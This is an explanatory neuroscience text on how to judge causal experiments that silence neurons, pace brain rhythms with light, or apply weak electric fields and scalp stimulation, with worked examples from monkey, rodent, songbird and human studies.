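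In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys tended to avoid the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP. In sessions with a clear bias, they were right only about 60% of the time when that target was correct, compared with 80–100% when the other one was. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also started out weaker in later sessions, which were days apart.

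Electrodes showed that the tissue stayed silent throughout each session, so the neurons had not recovered. At the end of some sessions, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side, and they still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side. The monkeys had overcome their bias in the trained task but not in general, which suggests that other neurons had taken over part of that task.

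Jeurissen and colleagues' findings may not explain the earlier null result as readily as they say. A bias that took hundreds of trials to fade should have been visible to Katz and colleagues, who tracked performance with a running average of 40 trials and, in 13 sessions, also tested the monkeys while the drug was going in. They saw no early dip. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that compensation is faster when some of LIP's neurons escape the drug. One of their own sessions supports this, because an injection of 8 microlitres, close to Katz and colleagues' average volume, had no effect on behaviour. However, it was that monkey's fourth session, when the bias was weakening anyway.

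The two groups also differed in which effects they did not find. Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys mainly became biased towards one side, with no consistent loss of sensitivity. They argue that silencing the LIP in one hemisphere should have this effect, because the LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence for both answers. Katz and colleagues had tried to reduce the other hemisphere's contribution in six further sessions by putting both targets on the side that the silenced LIP represents, and found no clear change.

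Silencing enough of LIP changes choices, at least for a while, so its activity isn't merely a side-effect. But nobody has shown that the ramp in its activity drives those choices. Silencing a neuron removes everything it does, so a monkey might avoid one side because it neglects that side, not because it has lost the evidence that LIP had added up.

### When a null result hides a backup

Jeurissen and colleagues write that "causation does not imply necessity". For example, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion and inactivation techniques, reports that permanently removing either structure causes only a temporary deficit, but removing both causes a lasting one. A researcher who removed one structure and tested the animal after it recovered might conclude that the structure plays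 no part in eye movements. The same experiment on the other structure would lead to the same conclusion, but the two conclusions can't both be right, since removing both structures causes a lasting deficit.

Brain imaging suggests which areas might compensate when LIP is silenced. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes two fMRI experiments in which researchers silenced LIP on one side with muscimol. In one, activity rose in attention-related regions of both hemispheres, most strongly in the frontal eye field. In the other, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas were more active on trials when the monkeys overcame their bias and chose the target on the affected side. These increases are good candidates for compensation, but to show that the extra activity enabled those choices, researchers would have to silence those areas too.

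Faster methods reduce this problem but don't remove it. Jeurissen and colleagues cite evidence that monkeys can compensate for optogenetic suppression of MT within a single trial. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues silenced the 6% of hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where the animals received cocaine. Other cells that had been quiet became active instead.

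### When a deficit comes from somewhere else

A clear deficit can also mislead, because silencing one region may disrupt another that produces the behavior. Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard discovered this partly by accident. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that Ölveczky damaged one rat's motor cortex while injecting muscimol, and decided to destroy that part of the cortex with a toxin to see whether a permanent lesion would have the same effect as the drug.

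*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) describes rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Muscimol in the motor cortex badly disrupted the movement in all five rats that received it. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats. Ten days afterwards, with no practice in between, it performed the movement as well as before. Briefly stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill in another five rats, so apparently any sudden change to the region's output could disrupt it.

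Otchy and colleagues found the cause of a similar discrepancy in zebra finches. A small brain region called Nif excites another, HVC, which controls the timing of the bird's song. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol, the song degraded within about 20 minutes and resembled the babbling of a young bird. But birds with permanent Nif lesions sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery.

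To see what happened in those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and then recovered over several hours. The birds began to sing again after about an hour, but some of their songs were severely degraded, and the pattern of HVC activity during song was abnormal. By the second day, the song was back to normal and the HVC pattern had largely recovered, mostly overnight. In a computer model of HVC as a chain of neurons, removing Nif's input slowed the activity and often stopped it early. Letting each neuron adjust its own excitability repaired the chain without practice. Real songs also slowed down and broke off early after the lesion.

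Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role in adult song "permissive", meaning that HVC needs Nif's input in the short term to function normally, but the input doesn't carry information essential to the song. A region with an "instructive" role contributes information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. A brief inactivation can't distinguish these roles, because suddenly silencing either kind of region causes a deficit.

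Recovery after a permanent lesion doesn't always separate them either. Slonina and colleagues point out that the brain is adaptable enough that other circuits could take over even an instructive role. The conditions under which the animal recovers can help tell them apart. The finches' songs returned in their old form without practice, which suggests that HVC had kept the song and only needed to rebalance itself. Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys improved while doing hundreds of trials, and only in the trained task, which looks more like they found another way to do it. If their original bias had come from shock to a connected area that then recovered, their preference for fruit on one side should probably have faded too.

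### Why "removing X stops Y" does not say what X does

Even if removing a part reliably stops a behaviour, and no other part is responsible, we still don't know what the part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with the processor of an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still loaded.

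Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some were necessary only for Donkey Kong, but transistors like these belong to general-purpose circuits, such as those that add numbers, which Donkey Kong happened to rely on during start-up when the other games didn't. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might call them Donkey Kong transistors, mistaking parts that a behaviour needs for parts specialised for that behaviour. Better surgery would not have prevented this mistake, because each lesion was perfectly precise and the chip couldn't heal or relearn.

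Jonas and Kording also imitated the LFP by adding up the switching of transistors in each of several areas of the chip. The totals showed rhythms at different frequencies in different areas, which they describe as epiphenomena of the computation. In the simulation, a transistor responds only to the voltages on its own wires, so the summed signal can't affect it. But the processor also has a clock, a regular signal it needs to compute. Recording the frequencies of all these signals wouldn't show that the clock is essential and the summed rhythms have no effect.

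The comparison with brains has limits. Neuroscientists usually silence thousands of related cells instead of one component, and a whole game is a complicated behaviour. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a larger unit, such as the console's graphics chip, might reveal roughly how functions are divided among the parts. They also think that lesions would be more informative if the processor only repeated a single arithmetic operation.

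Researchers can also learn more by predicting *how* a behaviour will fail. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) tested the idea that the superior colliculus detects when a monkey has enough evidence to stop deliberating. If so, silencing it on one side should raise the threshold for choices towards the opposite side, making them slower and rarer, without changing the other threshold. Monkeys given muscimol to silence it behaved this way, and in a model fitted to their choices and reaction times, the threshold rose by 31.9%. The drug also slowed simple eye movements to that side by about 50 milliseconds, so some of the delay may have come from the movement rather than the decision. Still, this result is much better evidence for a particular role for the colliculus than a general drop in accuracy would be.

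### A checklist for judging a study

Six questions help in deciding how much to trust an experiment that silences or drives neurons:

1. *Did the researchers verify the change in the target?* They should record from the tissue during the behaviour, ideally at several distances from the injection or light. Jeurissen and colleagues' electrode was on average 3.6 millimetres from the first injection site, so the silence it detected showed that the drug had spread widely. Without such recordings, a null result may only mean that the treatment missed.

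2. *Does a larger dose have a larger effect?* In Jeurissen and colleagues' chemogenetic monkey, the bias grew with the dose of the activating drug. In the finches, the more of Nif the current had destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed. Katz and colleagues found no such relation for LIP, which they thought was because even their lowest doses were high enough for the full effect.

3. *Does the same treatment at a control site leave the behaviour alone?* Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol just above Nif, and so closer to HVC, and the birds sang normally. This made it unlikely that the drug had disrupted the song by leaking into HVC. In optogenetics, a useful control is to shine the same light on animals without the light-sensitive protein.

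4. *What happens in a control task?* If silencing is supposed to impair memory, the animal should still manage a task with the same stimuli and movements but nothing to remember. *Multiscale chemogenetic dissection of fronto-temporal top-down regulation for object memory in primates* reports this result after silencing part of the frontal cortex, and also shows that the drug had no effect on memory before the neurons had the artificial receptor. A null result needs the opposite kind of control, a task that the treatment does impair, such as Katz and colleagues' free choice between targets.

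5. *How does the effect change over time?* An average over a whole session can hide a deficit that lasts 100 trials, so the earliest trials of the first session deserve separate analysis. For a deficit that appears at once, the researchers should also test whether it survives a permanent lesion, and whether any recovery depends on practice.

6. *Does restoring the activity rescue the behaviour?* Recovery after the drug wears off is only weak evidence, because any connected areas that the drug disturbed recover as well. A stronger test is to replace only the missing activity while the region stays silent. With Nif silenced, for example, a steady artificial input to HVC should restore the song if Nif merely keeps HVC excitable. If only an input with the right pattern worked, Nif would be supplying information.

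## Testing whether a brain rhythm does any work

Silencing a brain region can show that an animal needs the cells there to fire, but a claim about a rhythm is about when they fire. Evidence that a rhythm affects cognition has to show that spikes sent in regular bursts have an effect that the same number sent in an even stream doesn't.

### Communication through coherence

The most influential account of what the bursts might achieve is "communication through coherence", which the neuroscientist Pascal Fries proposed in 2005. Coherence measures how steadily two signals keep the same phase relation at a given frequency, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The proposal has five steps:

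1. Fast-spiking interneurons, a type of inhibitory cell, fire together and briefly stop their excitatory neighbours from firing.
2. The inhibition wears off, and for a few milliseconds the neighbours respond readily to input. Then the interneurons fire again. At about 40 repetitions a second, this cycle is a gamma rhythm.
3. Spikes from another area have a large effect if they arrive during one of these windows, and a small one if they arrive while the inhibition is strong.
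4. A sending area that oscillates at the same frequency and in the right phase therefore gets its spikes through, while those of an out-of-phase rival mostly fail.
5. By changing which areas are aligned, the brain can change which ones communicate, for example when attention moves, without altering any synapses.

A simple calculation shows how much alignment could matter. Let the sender's firing rate be *r*[1 + *a* cos(*ωt* − *φ*)], and let the receiver's responsiveness vary as 1 + *m* cos(*ωt*). Averaged over many cycles, the input that gets through is

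*r*[1 + (*am*/2) cos *φ*].

If both quantities swing by 80% (*a* = *m* = 0.8), an aligned sender has 32% more effect on the receiver than it would without the rhythms, and a sender in the opposite phase has 32% less. The aligned sender therefore has nearly twice the effect of the other, although both send the same number of spikes. But if the two areas oscillate at 40 and 45 Hz, they drift in and out of alignment five times a second, and the average advantage is zero.

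Akam and Kullmann (2012), in *Efficient “Communication through Coherence” Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals*, modelled a harder problem, in which the receiver has to pick out one signal among distracting ones. The receiver could do this only if the wanted input differed from the others in the amplitude, phase or frequency of its oscillation. Accuracy fell sharply when the distractors oscillated in the same frequency band but with no fixed phase.

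### The case that gamma is a by-product

The need for matching frequencies is a problem for Fries's hypothesis. In 2010, Supratim Ray and John Maunsell showed that the frequency of gamma in monkeys' visual cortex rises with the contrast of the image. An object whose parts differ in contrast therefore produces different frequencies in neighbouring patches of cortex, which would make it hard for their rhythms to stay aligned. Two patches that differ by 5 Hz could still be partly aligned over a tenth of a second, so the finding is stronger evidence against a lasting link than against a brief one.

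Björn Merker argued in 2013 that gamma oscillations are a sign of an active cortex balancing excitation against inhibition, not a mechanism for any particular mental function.

Coherence between areas may also have a simpler cause. Field potentials come mostly from synaptic currents. In *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication based on connectivity*, Schneider, Broggini and colleagues (2021) explain that neurons firing rhythmically in one area produce these currents both locally and in the areas they connect to. Electrodes in the two areas then pick up currents caused by the same spikes, so the recordings are coherent whether or not the receiving neurons fire in time with the rhythm.

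In simplified form, let the sender's rhythm have power *P*, let a fraction *w* of its amplitude appear in the receiver's field potential, and let the receiver's unrelated activity have power *N*. The squared coherence between the two recordings is

*C*² = *w*²*P* / (*w*²*P* + *N*).

With *w* = 0.2 and *N* = 1, raising *P* from 5 to 25 raises *C*² from about 0.17 to 0.5, even though the connection is no stronger and no neuron in the receiving area needs to have changed its firing. If attention strengthens the sender's gamma, coherence will therefore rise too.

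Optogenetic experiments and network simulations by Schneider and colleagues indicate that coherence between brain areas depends mainly on the currents arriving from the sending area, not on rhythmic firing in the receiving area. In the Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* (2022), Schneider recalls that the idea was already a few years old, but nobody had put it into an equation and collected experimental evidence. In *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023) added that attention also shifts the gamma frequency in the primary visual cortex. In their model, the sending area's peak frequency largely determines how much coherence changes.

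On this view, the areas are coherent because they communicate, and Fries had the causal order backwards. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence*, which describes both positions, acknowledges that Fries's version still lacks definitive causal evidence. The reversal removes much of the support for his hypothesis but does not refute it. Spikes might still have more effect when they arrive at the right moment, but measuring coherence between field potentials is a poor way to test this.

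Recordings from identified cell types are more relevant. *Distinct feedforward and feedback pathways for cell-type specific attention effects* reports that incoming gamma rhythms drove fast-spiking interneurons in the middle layer of the receiving area, but not excitatory neurons. In mice, gamma at about 55 Hz in the visual part of the thalamus engaged almost only one class of inhibitory cell in the primary visual cortex. These findings are a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a rhythmic message reaches the excitatory cells directly. The sending area could still influence those cells by setting the timing of the inhibition they receive.

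More recordings of whole areas are unlikely to resolve the dispute over whether coherence causes communication or results from it. In the model in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, communication between two visual areas is strongest at the frequencies where coherence peaks, but only because a single mechanism produces both. *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain* (Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues, 2026) compares several proposed mechanisms with human recordings across the whole brain, but choosing between the two causal orders requires an intervention.

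### Driving gamma with light

Jessica Cardin, one of the sceptics in the San Diego debate, had helped carry out an early intervention of this kind. In *Driving fast-spiking cells induces gamma rhythm and controls sensory responses*, Cardin, Carlén and colleagues (2009) made fast-spiking interneurons sensitive to light in the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They drove these cells in anaesthetised mice with one-millisecond pulses of light at rates from 8 to 200 Hz.

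Light pulses that drove the interneurons at 20 to 80 Hz strengthened the LFP at the same frequency. Pulses at 8 Hz did not, although the interneurons fired reliably. Driving excitatory cells instead strengthened rhythms of 8 to 24 Hz but not gamma. Even irregular pulses to the interneurons, with frequencies spread evenly over a broad range, selectively strengthened gamma, so the circuit evidently resonates at gamma frequencies. Blocking excitatory synapses largely eliminated the light-driven gamma, although the interneurons kept firing.

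Both camps can accept this evidence about how gamma arises, because a circuit can resonate without the resonance serving a function. To test whether gamma creates brief periods when cells respond more readily to input, Cardin and colleagues used light to drive the interneurons at 40 Hz and flicked a whisker at one of five points in the cycle. They recorded 20 excitatory cells in three animals. At three of the five points, the cells responded more weakly than they did without the light. The delay and precision of the response also depended on the point in the cycle. The light pulses were the same each time, so these differences came from the timing of the inhibition, not its total amount.

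Still, the result may not depend on the rhythm, because a single volley of inhibition just before the whisker moved might have weakened the response just as much. To test whether the rhythm matters, researchers would have to keep the time since the last volley constant and vary whether the earlier volleys were regular.

In a later experiment, awake mice had to detect whisker stimuli. Driving their fast-spiking interneurons with light at gamma frequencies helped them detect faint stimuli but made them worse at detecting stronger ones. When the researchers aligned repeated touches with the light, detection of faint stimuli improved only if the signal from the whisker reached the cortex 20–25 milliseconds, or about one gamma cycle, after the interneurons had fired together. Timing on the scale of gamma can therefore change what an animal perceives. But the light supplied the timing, and natural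 gamma is weaker and less regular, so it may not have the same benefit.

### Separating the timing of spikes from their number

Light changes a rhythm only by changing spikes. An animal with a paced rhythm may therefore differ from an unpaced one in how many spikes its neurons fire and how many neurons fire together, as well as in when they fire. Comparing two kinds of stimulation, instead of stimulation with none, can separate some of these differences:

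| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses at two different phases of the natural rhythm | Number and strength of pulses | Phase |
| Regular and irregular pulses at the same average rate | Number and strength of pulses | Regularity |
| Pacing at two frequencies | Cells and strength of pulses | Frequency, and usually the number of pulses per second |

Shifting the phase of the light pulses is the cleanest of these tests. It keeps the amount of light the same, but the number of spikes removed may still vary. Neurons fire more at some phases than at others, so a pulse that silences them removes more spikes at a busy phase than at a quiet one. Researchers can check this by recording from the cells. They can also look for a reversal, where one phase works best in one part of a task and the opposite phase works best in another. The number of spikes removed could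 explain a reversal on its own only if the best number differed between the two parts.

*Enhancement of encoding and retrieval functions through theta phase-specific manipulation of hippocampus* describes a 2014 experiment in which a closed-loop system detected the phase of a mouse's own theta rhythm (about 4–12 Hz) and triggered a light at specific phases. The light briefly inhibited CA1, an output region of the hippocampus, while mice learned where a reward was and then had to recall the location to reach it. Inhibition during the learning part improved performance when triggered at the peak of theta, whereas inhibition during the recall part improved it when triggered at the trough. This fits a model in which the hippocampus takes in new information during one half of each theta cycle and retrieves old information during the other, so that inhibiting it during the half not needed for the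 current task reduces interference.

Other closed-loop experiments also found that phase matters, though without a reversal. In *Theta-phase-specific modulation of dentate gyrus memory neurons*, researchers used light to reactivate hippocampal cells that store a memory. Stimulation at the trough of theta was better at making mice behave as if they remembered than stimulation at the peak or at a fixed frequency. *Interneuron theta phase locking controls seizure susceptibility*, a 2025 preprint, reports that changing the theta phase at which chosen interneurons fire affects how prone the brain is to seizures. In both cases, the effect of the same cells' firing depended on its timing relative to the natural rhythm. This bears more directly on the disputed claim than evidence that an artificial rhythm has effects.

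### Pacing theta too fast

Theta is unusually easy to control because its pacemaker cells lie in a separate area, the medial septum. Quirk, Zutshi and colleagues (2021), in *Precisely timed theta oscillations are selectively required during the encoding phase*, used light to drive these cells in mice at 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 or 20 Hz, overriding the natural theta of 6–9 Hz. The mice had to alternate left and right turns in a figure-of-eight maze to get food. This task depends on the hippocampus only if there is a delay between runs, so a version without the delay served as a control.

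Pacing at 10, 12 and 20 Hz impaired performance with delays of 2 and 10 seconds. Pacing at 4, 6 and 8 Hz had no detectable effect, and no frequency affected performance on the continuous version. Mice that received light without theta pacing also performed normally.

The comparison between 8 and 12 Hz is the most informative. At both frequencies, the light drove the same septal cells and had similar effects on where and how much neurons fired in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Only 12 Hz pacing harmed memory, so a change in firing rates is unlikely to explain the harm. The two conditions weren't perfectly matched, because 12 Hz pacing delivers 50% more pulses per second. Pacing at 12 Hz, but not at 8 Hz, also locked the spikes of hippocampal cells more tightly to the rhythm.

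Quirk and colleagues then paced theta at 12 Hz in only part of the maze. With a 10-second delay, memory was worse when they did this in the return arms, where a mouse could still tell from its location which way it had just turned. Pacing everywhere else made no detectable difference, even in the stretch where the mouse had to remember its last turn and choose the next. The researchers conclude that the timing of theta matters for storing information. They also consider that the mice may have stored the information earlier, at the reward, and that fast pacing on the way back disrupted it.

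The title of the study calls precisely timed theta "required", but the mice coped well with a rhythm of 4 Hz, far from the natural frequency. They did badly when the rhythm was too fast. Perhaps each cycle has to last long enough for some process to finish. If so, keeping the frequency below some limit would matter more than its exact value.

The effects also depend on which function researchers measure. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, and some theories hold that the timing of their spikes within each theta cycle creates this spacing. Lepperød, Christensen and colleagues (2021) used optogenetics to pace parvalbumin-positive cells in the medial septum, and found that this disrupted the timing of grid cells' spikes but left their spatial pattern intact. Grid cells in Quirk and colleagues' mice also kept their spatial pattern. Normal theta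 timing therefore seems unnecessary for maintaining that pattern.

In rats, researchers weakened theta by stimulating the septum at a particular phase of the rhythm. *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay* reports that hippocampal cells still fired at their preferred locations, but no longer in their usual rapid sequences. The rats were much worse at learning the part of a maze task that required them to remember where they had just been, but their learning of an easier part was unaffected. One reviewer pointed out that these sequences are hard to measure once theta is disrupted. The stimulation also made hippocampal cells fire extra spikes, which didn't happen in the comparison group, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of spike timing from those of spike number.

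### From a current on the scalp to a natural rhythm

Researchers can rarely use optogenetics in people, so many turn to transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS), which passes a weak rhythmic current between electrodes on the scalp. If people do better on a memory test during 6 Hz tACS, it is tempting to conclude that the brain's own 6 Hz rhythm supports memory. That conclusion depends on five things being true:

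1. Enough current reaches the brain to affect neurons.
2. The effect comes from the electric field in the brain, and not from nerves in the skin.
3. The current changes the rhythm in the intended way, for example by making neurons fire more regularly.
4. This change is what alters performance.
5. The natural rhythm affects performance in the same way as the imposed one.

Krause, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains single-neuron activity in the primate brain*, cite an estimate that the scalp diverts 75% of the applied current away from the brain. They gave two macaques a typical human dose, a current alternating between +2 and −2 milliamps. The electric field deep in the brain peaked at only 0.28 V/m in one animal and 0.35 V/m in the other.

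Researchers recorded 197 cells in the hippocampus and basal ganglia of monkeys looking at a fixed point, while alternating five-minute blocks of real and sham transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) at 5, 10, 20 or 40 Hz. Only 14 cells changed their firing rate, about as many as expected by chance. But 86 cells changed how closely their spikes followed the rhythm of the stimulation, and 77 of those followed it more closely. This makes tACS attractive for testing rhythms, since it can shift the timing of spikes without noticeably changing their number. However, cells that tended to fire in rapid bursts did so slightly less during stimulation. The monkeys also had no demanding task to do, so the experiment couldn't show whether the new timing affected their cognition.

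#### Nerves in the skin

Asamoah, Khatoun and Mc Laughlin (2019), in *tACS motor system effects can be caused by transcutaneous stimulation*, proposed that the current works mainly by stimulating nerves in the skin. With one milliamp of tACS, the field in the skin easily reaches 20 V/m, well above the 4–6 V/m needed to excite nerves there, while the field in the cortex stays below 1 V/m. Most people feel a tingle, and skin nerves that fire in time with the current could pass its rhythm to the brain, as a flickering light does through the eyes.

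To separate the current's direct effect on the brain from its effect through nerves in the skin, researchers recorded neurons in the motor cortex of anaesthetised rats. They either removed the scalp and stimulated through the skull, or stimulated the skin of a limb, from which very little current, if any, reached the brain. In both conditions, neurons fired in time with the current, as measured by the phase-locking value, which is 0 if spikes occur equally at all phases and 1 if they all occur at one phase. In one example, stimulation through the skull raised this value from 0.14 to 0.38, and in another, stimulation of a forelimb raised it from 0.05 to 0.39. In people, numbing the scalp reduced the effect of transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) on hand tremor, and tACS applied to the arm still synchronised tremor with the current.

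The skin route is therefore enough to produce some effects that researchers had attributed to the cortex. But the direct route may still matter. In the same rats, stimulation through the skull entrained neurons even at the lowest currents, which produced fields of roughly 0.9 V/m or less. In 2020, Pedro Vieira, Matthew Krause and Christopher Pack tested the skin explanation in monkeys by numbing the scalp with an anaesthetic cream. Neurons in the hippocampus and visual cortex still followed the current, with no significant difference due to the cream. Both results can be right, because the motor system responds strongly to touch, and tremor is a different outcome from spike timing in the visual cortex.

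The review *From Cranium to Brain* (2026) gathers evidence that scalp stimulation also excites nerves of the head and neck. These nerves act on the locus coeruleus and raphe, brainstem centres that influence activity across the brain, so stimulation could change behaviour without making any cortical neuron follow the current. The review proposes that results reflect a weighted sum of the current's direct effect on the brain and its effect through these nerves, and calls for control conditions that mask both. An ordinary sham, which turns the current on briefly and then off, may feel the same as real stimulation but doesn't keep these nerves active for as long.

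#### Competition with the brain's own rhythms

Even if the field reaches the neurons, it might still do the opposite of what the experimenter wanted. Krause, Vieira and colleagues (*Brain stimulation competes with ongoing oscillations for control of spike timing*, 2022) recorded from V4, a visual area where many neurons already fire in step with a natural rhythm of about 5 Hz. When they applied 5 Hz tACS at about 1 V/m, 47 of 157 neurons became less rhythmic and only 17 became more so. The median phase-locking value fell from 0.066 to 0.031, with no significant change in firing rate.

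Neurons that followed the natural rhythm most closely tended to lose the most rhythmicity during tACS. This pattern held in two analyses designed to guard against regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme values to be less extreme when measured again. Where the natural rhythm was weak, tACS had the expected effect of making some neurons more rhythmic. It did so in 27 of 123 V4 neurons at 20 Hz and in 9 of 21 hippocampal neurons at 5 Hz.

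Krause and colleagues explain this as a competition. A weak current pulls a neuron away from its usual phase without locking it to a new one, and a stronger current imposes a new phase. For one neuron, the phase-locking value was 0.159 without stimulation, about zero with a peak current of 1 milliamp, and 0.158 with 2 milliamps. The neuron's preferred phase had moved by more than 100 degrees between the first and last conditions, but comparing only their phase-locking values would suggest that the current had done nothing.

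This makes behavioural results hard to interpret unless someone has recorded the neurons. If 5 Hz tACS makes people worse at a task, the 5 Hz rhythm might interfere with the task, or the rhythm might help and the current might have weakened it. A null result is also ambiguous, because the current could have strengthened the rhythm in some cells and weakened it in others. Krause and colleagues often saw opposite changes in neurons only 150 micrometres apart.

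Cabral-Calderin and Henry (2025), in *Sensory stimuli dominate over rhythmic electrical stimulation in modulating behavior*, also tested tACS against a rhythm in sound. People listened for brief silent gaps in sounds whose pitch wavered twice a second, while tACS ran at the same frequency. The researchers varied the lag between the two rhythms and analysed data from 27 people. Whether someone detected a gap depended on where it fell in the sound's cycle. Adding the phase of the current to the statistical model of gap detection didn't improve its predictions.

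At each person's best lag, tACS appeared to strengthen the influence of the sound's rhythm, but the effect was no larger than chance would produce. Some lag will look best by chance even if the current does nothing, so the researchers shuffled the lag labels and repeated the analysis to see how large an effect chance alone would give. Experiments that tune the stimulation to each participant need this kind of check.

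In a second experiment, 24 people listened for gaps in a sound that had no rhythm of its own. This time, detection rose and fell with the current in 17 of them, although the most effective frequency differed from person to person. So an electrical rhythm can influence perception when nothing stronger competes with it. The behavioural results alone don't show whether the current acted on the auditory cortex directly or through nerves in the head, or whether the brain's own rhythm would influence perception in the same way without the current.

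### Theta, gamma and alpha

The evidence for a causal role is strongest for theta, at least in the hippocampus. The phase-triggered experiments are better evidence than the pacing experiments because they leave the animal's own rhythm in place and show that the effect of a pulse depends on the rhythm's phase. They support a role for theta in storing and recalling recent information. They don't show that the theta-frequency field has any effect of its own, since the spikes and synaptic inputs that accompany it would be enough to explain the results.

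Precisely timed inhibition affects how cortical cells respond to touch, so the process behind gamma is more than a side-effect. But the whisker experiments drove only one patch of cortex, and Fries's hypothesis is about the alignment of gamma between two areas. Supporting it would take an experiment that shifted the phase of one area's gamma relative to the other's, kept the number of spikes in both the same, and found that less information got through. Until then, the explanation by Schneider and colleagues is the better default for coherence, since it requires only that the areas are connected and that the sending area is rhythmic.

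The evidence on alpha is much weaker. Closing the eyes strengthens alpha, and Krause and colleagues cite studies in which it also reduced the later effects of tACS, as one would expect if a strong natural rhythm resists an imposed one. But closing the eyes also removes visual input. The same paper links imagining movements to stronger beta rhythms, yet imagining movements seems to make tACS *more* effective. Even if alpha does resist an outside current, that wouldn't show that it has a role in attention or perception, because a rhythm without one could be just as hard to shift.

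## Testing whether the brain's electric field moves neurons

To study the brain's electric field apart from the spikes and synaptic currents that come with it, researchers have to set the field from outside, or leave it in place and remove the synapses. They have done both, mostly in slices of living brain tissue. The evidence that electric fields can affect neurons is now strong, but there is much weaker evidence that the brain's own fields do so in a healthy animal, or that this changes the animal's behavior.

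### How much a field changes a neuron's voltage

A field affects a neuron mainly because the cell is long. Suppose a field of 1 V/m (1 mV/mm) points along a pyramidal cell 1 millimetre long. The voltage outside the cell then differs by 1 millivolt between the two ends. The fluid inside the cell conducts well, so the voltage inside differs by less. The membrane voltage, *V*ₘ = *V*ᵢ − *V*ₑ (inside minus outside), therefore rises at one end of the cell and falls at the other, by roughly half a millivolt at most.

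A field's effect on a neuron therefore depends on the field's direction. *Differential polarization of cortical pyramidal neuron dendrites through weak extracellular fields* simulates a pyramidal cell in a field running along its length. The field shifts the voltage of the cell body one way and has the opposite effect at the far end of the apical dendrite, the long branch that reaches towards the brain's surface. Reversing the field reverses both shifts.

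Spikes usually start near the cell body, so the shift there matters most. *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation* reports that in slices of rat hippocampus and cortex, a steady field of 1 V/m shifts the voltage at a pyramidal cell's body by about 0.2 millivolts. *Transcranial Electrical Stimulation Accelerates Human Sleep Homeostasis* uses the same figure as typical of rat hippocampal cells. For weak fields, the shift grows in proportion to the field *E*:

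Δ*V* = *λE*, with *λ* ≈ 0.2 mV per V/m.

A resting pyramidal cell fires when its membrane potential rises by about 25 mV. An electric field shifts that potential by about 0.2 mV for each V/m of field strength, so a field acting alone would need a strength of about 125 V/m to make the cell fire. Fields in the living brain are usually below 5 V/m.

| Field | Strength (V/m) | Shift at the cell body (mV) | Share of the distance to threshold |
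|---|---|---|---|
| Human dose of tACS, measured in monkeys | 0.28–0.35 | 0.06–0.07 | under 0.3% |
| Reference field | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8% |
| Theta rhythm in the hippocampus | about 4 | 0.8 | 3% |
| Usual upper limit in the living brain | 5 | 1 | 4% |
| Field needed to fire a resting cell | 125 | 25 | 100% |

Seizures are a special case because far more cells fire together, and their fields add up. Researchers have known since the early 1980s that slices of hippocampus can fire in synchronised bursts even when their chemical synapses aren't working. Few people now dispute that fields help synchronise neurons in such extreme conditions. The debate is about whether the much weaker fields of ordinary activity do too.

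The figure of 0.2 millivolts is for a steady, uniform field that points along the cell. In earlier slice experiments with uniform fields, the shift shrank as the field alternated faster, so the table probably overstates the effect of a uniform field that alternates at gamma frequencies. The effect also depends on the cell's shape. *Cell-type dependence of effects from transcranial electric brain stimulation* (2026) simulated many types of cortical neuron in a field of 1 V/m and found that the response at each frequency depends on the type of cell.

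### Why a weak field can change the timing of a spike

A neuron in a working brain is rarely at rest. Synaptic input keeps pushing it towards threshold, and a small push from a field can decide when it gets there. If the voltage is climbing at a rate *s*, a shift of Δ*V* moves the spike by about

Δ*t* = Δ*V* / *s*.

Suppose the input raises the voltage by 10 millivolts over 100 milliseconds, or 0.1 millivolts per millisecond. A field of 1 V/m then makes the cell fire about 2 milliseconds earlier or later, depending on the field's direction. A theta field of 4 V/m moves the spike by about 8 milliseconds, which is around 6% of a theta cycle at 8 Hz. But if a volley of input raises the voltage by 10 millivolts in 2 milliseconds, the same theta field moves the spike by only 0.16 milliseconds. Fields should therefore shift spike timing most in cells that approach threshold slowly.

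Noise can easily hide the field's effect on any one cell. A shift of 0.2 millivolts is about as large as a pyramidal cell's internal noise, which *Immediate neurophysiological effects* puts at 0.2–0.4 millivolts, and much smaller than the fluctuations caused by synaptic input in a living brain.

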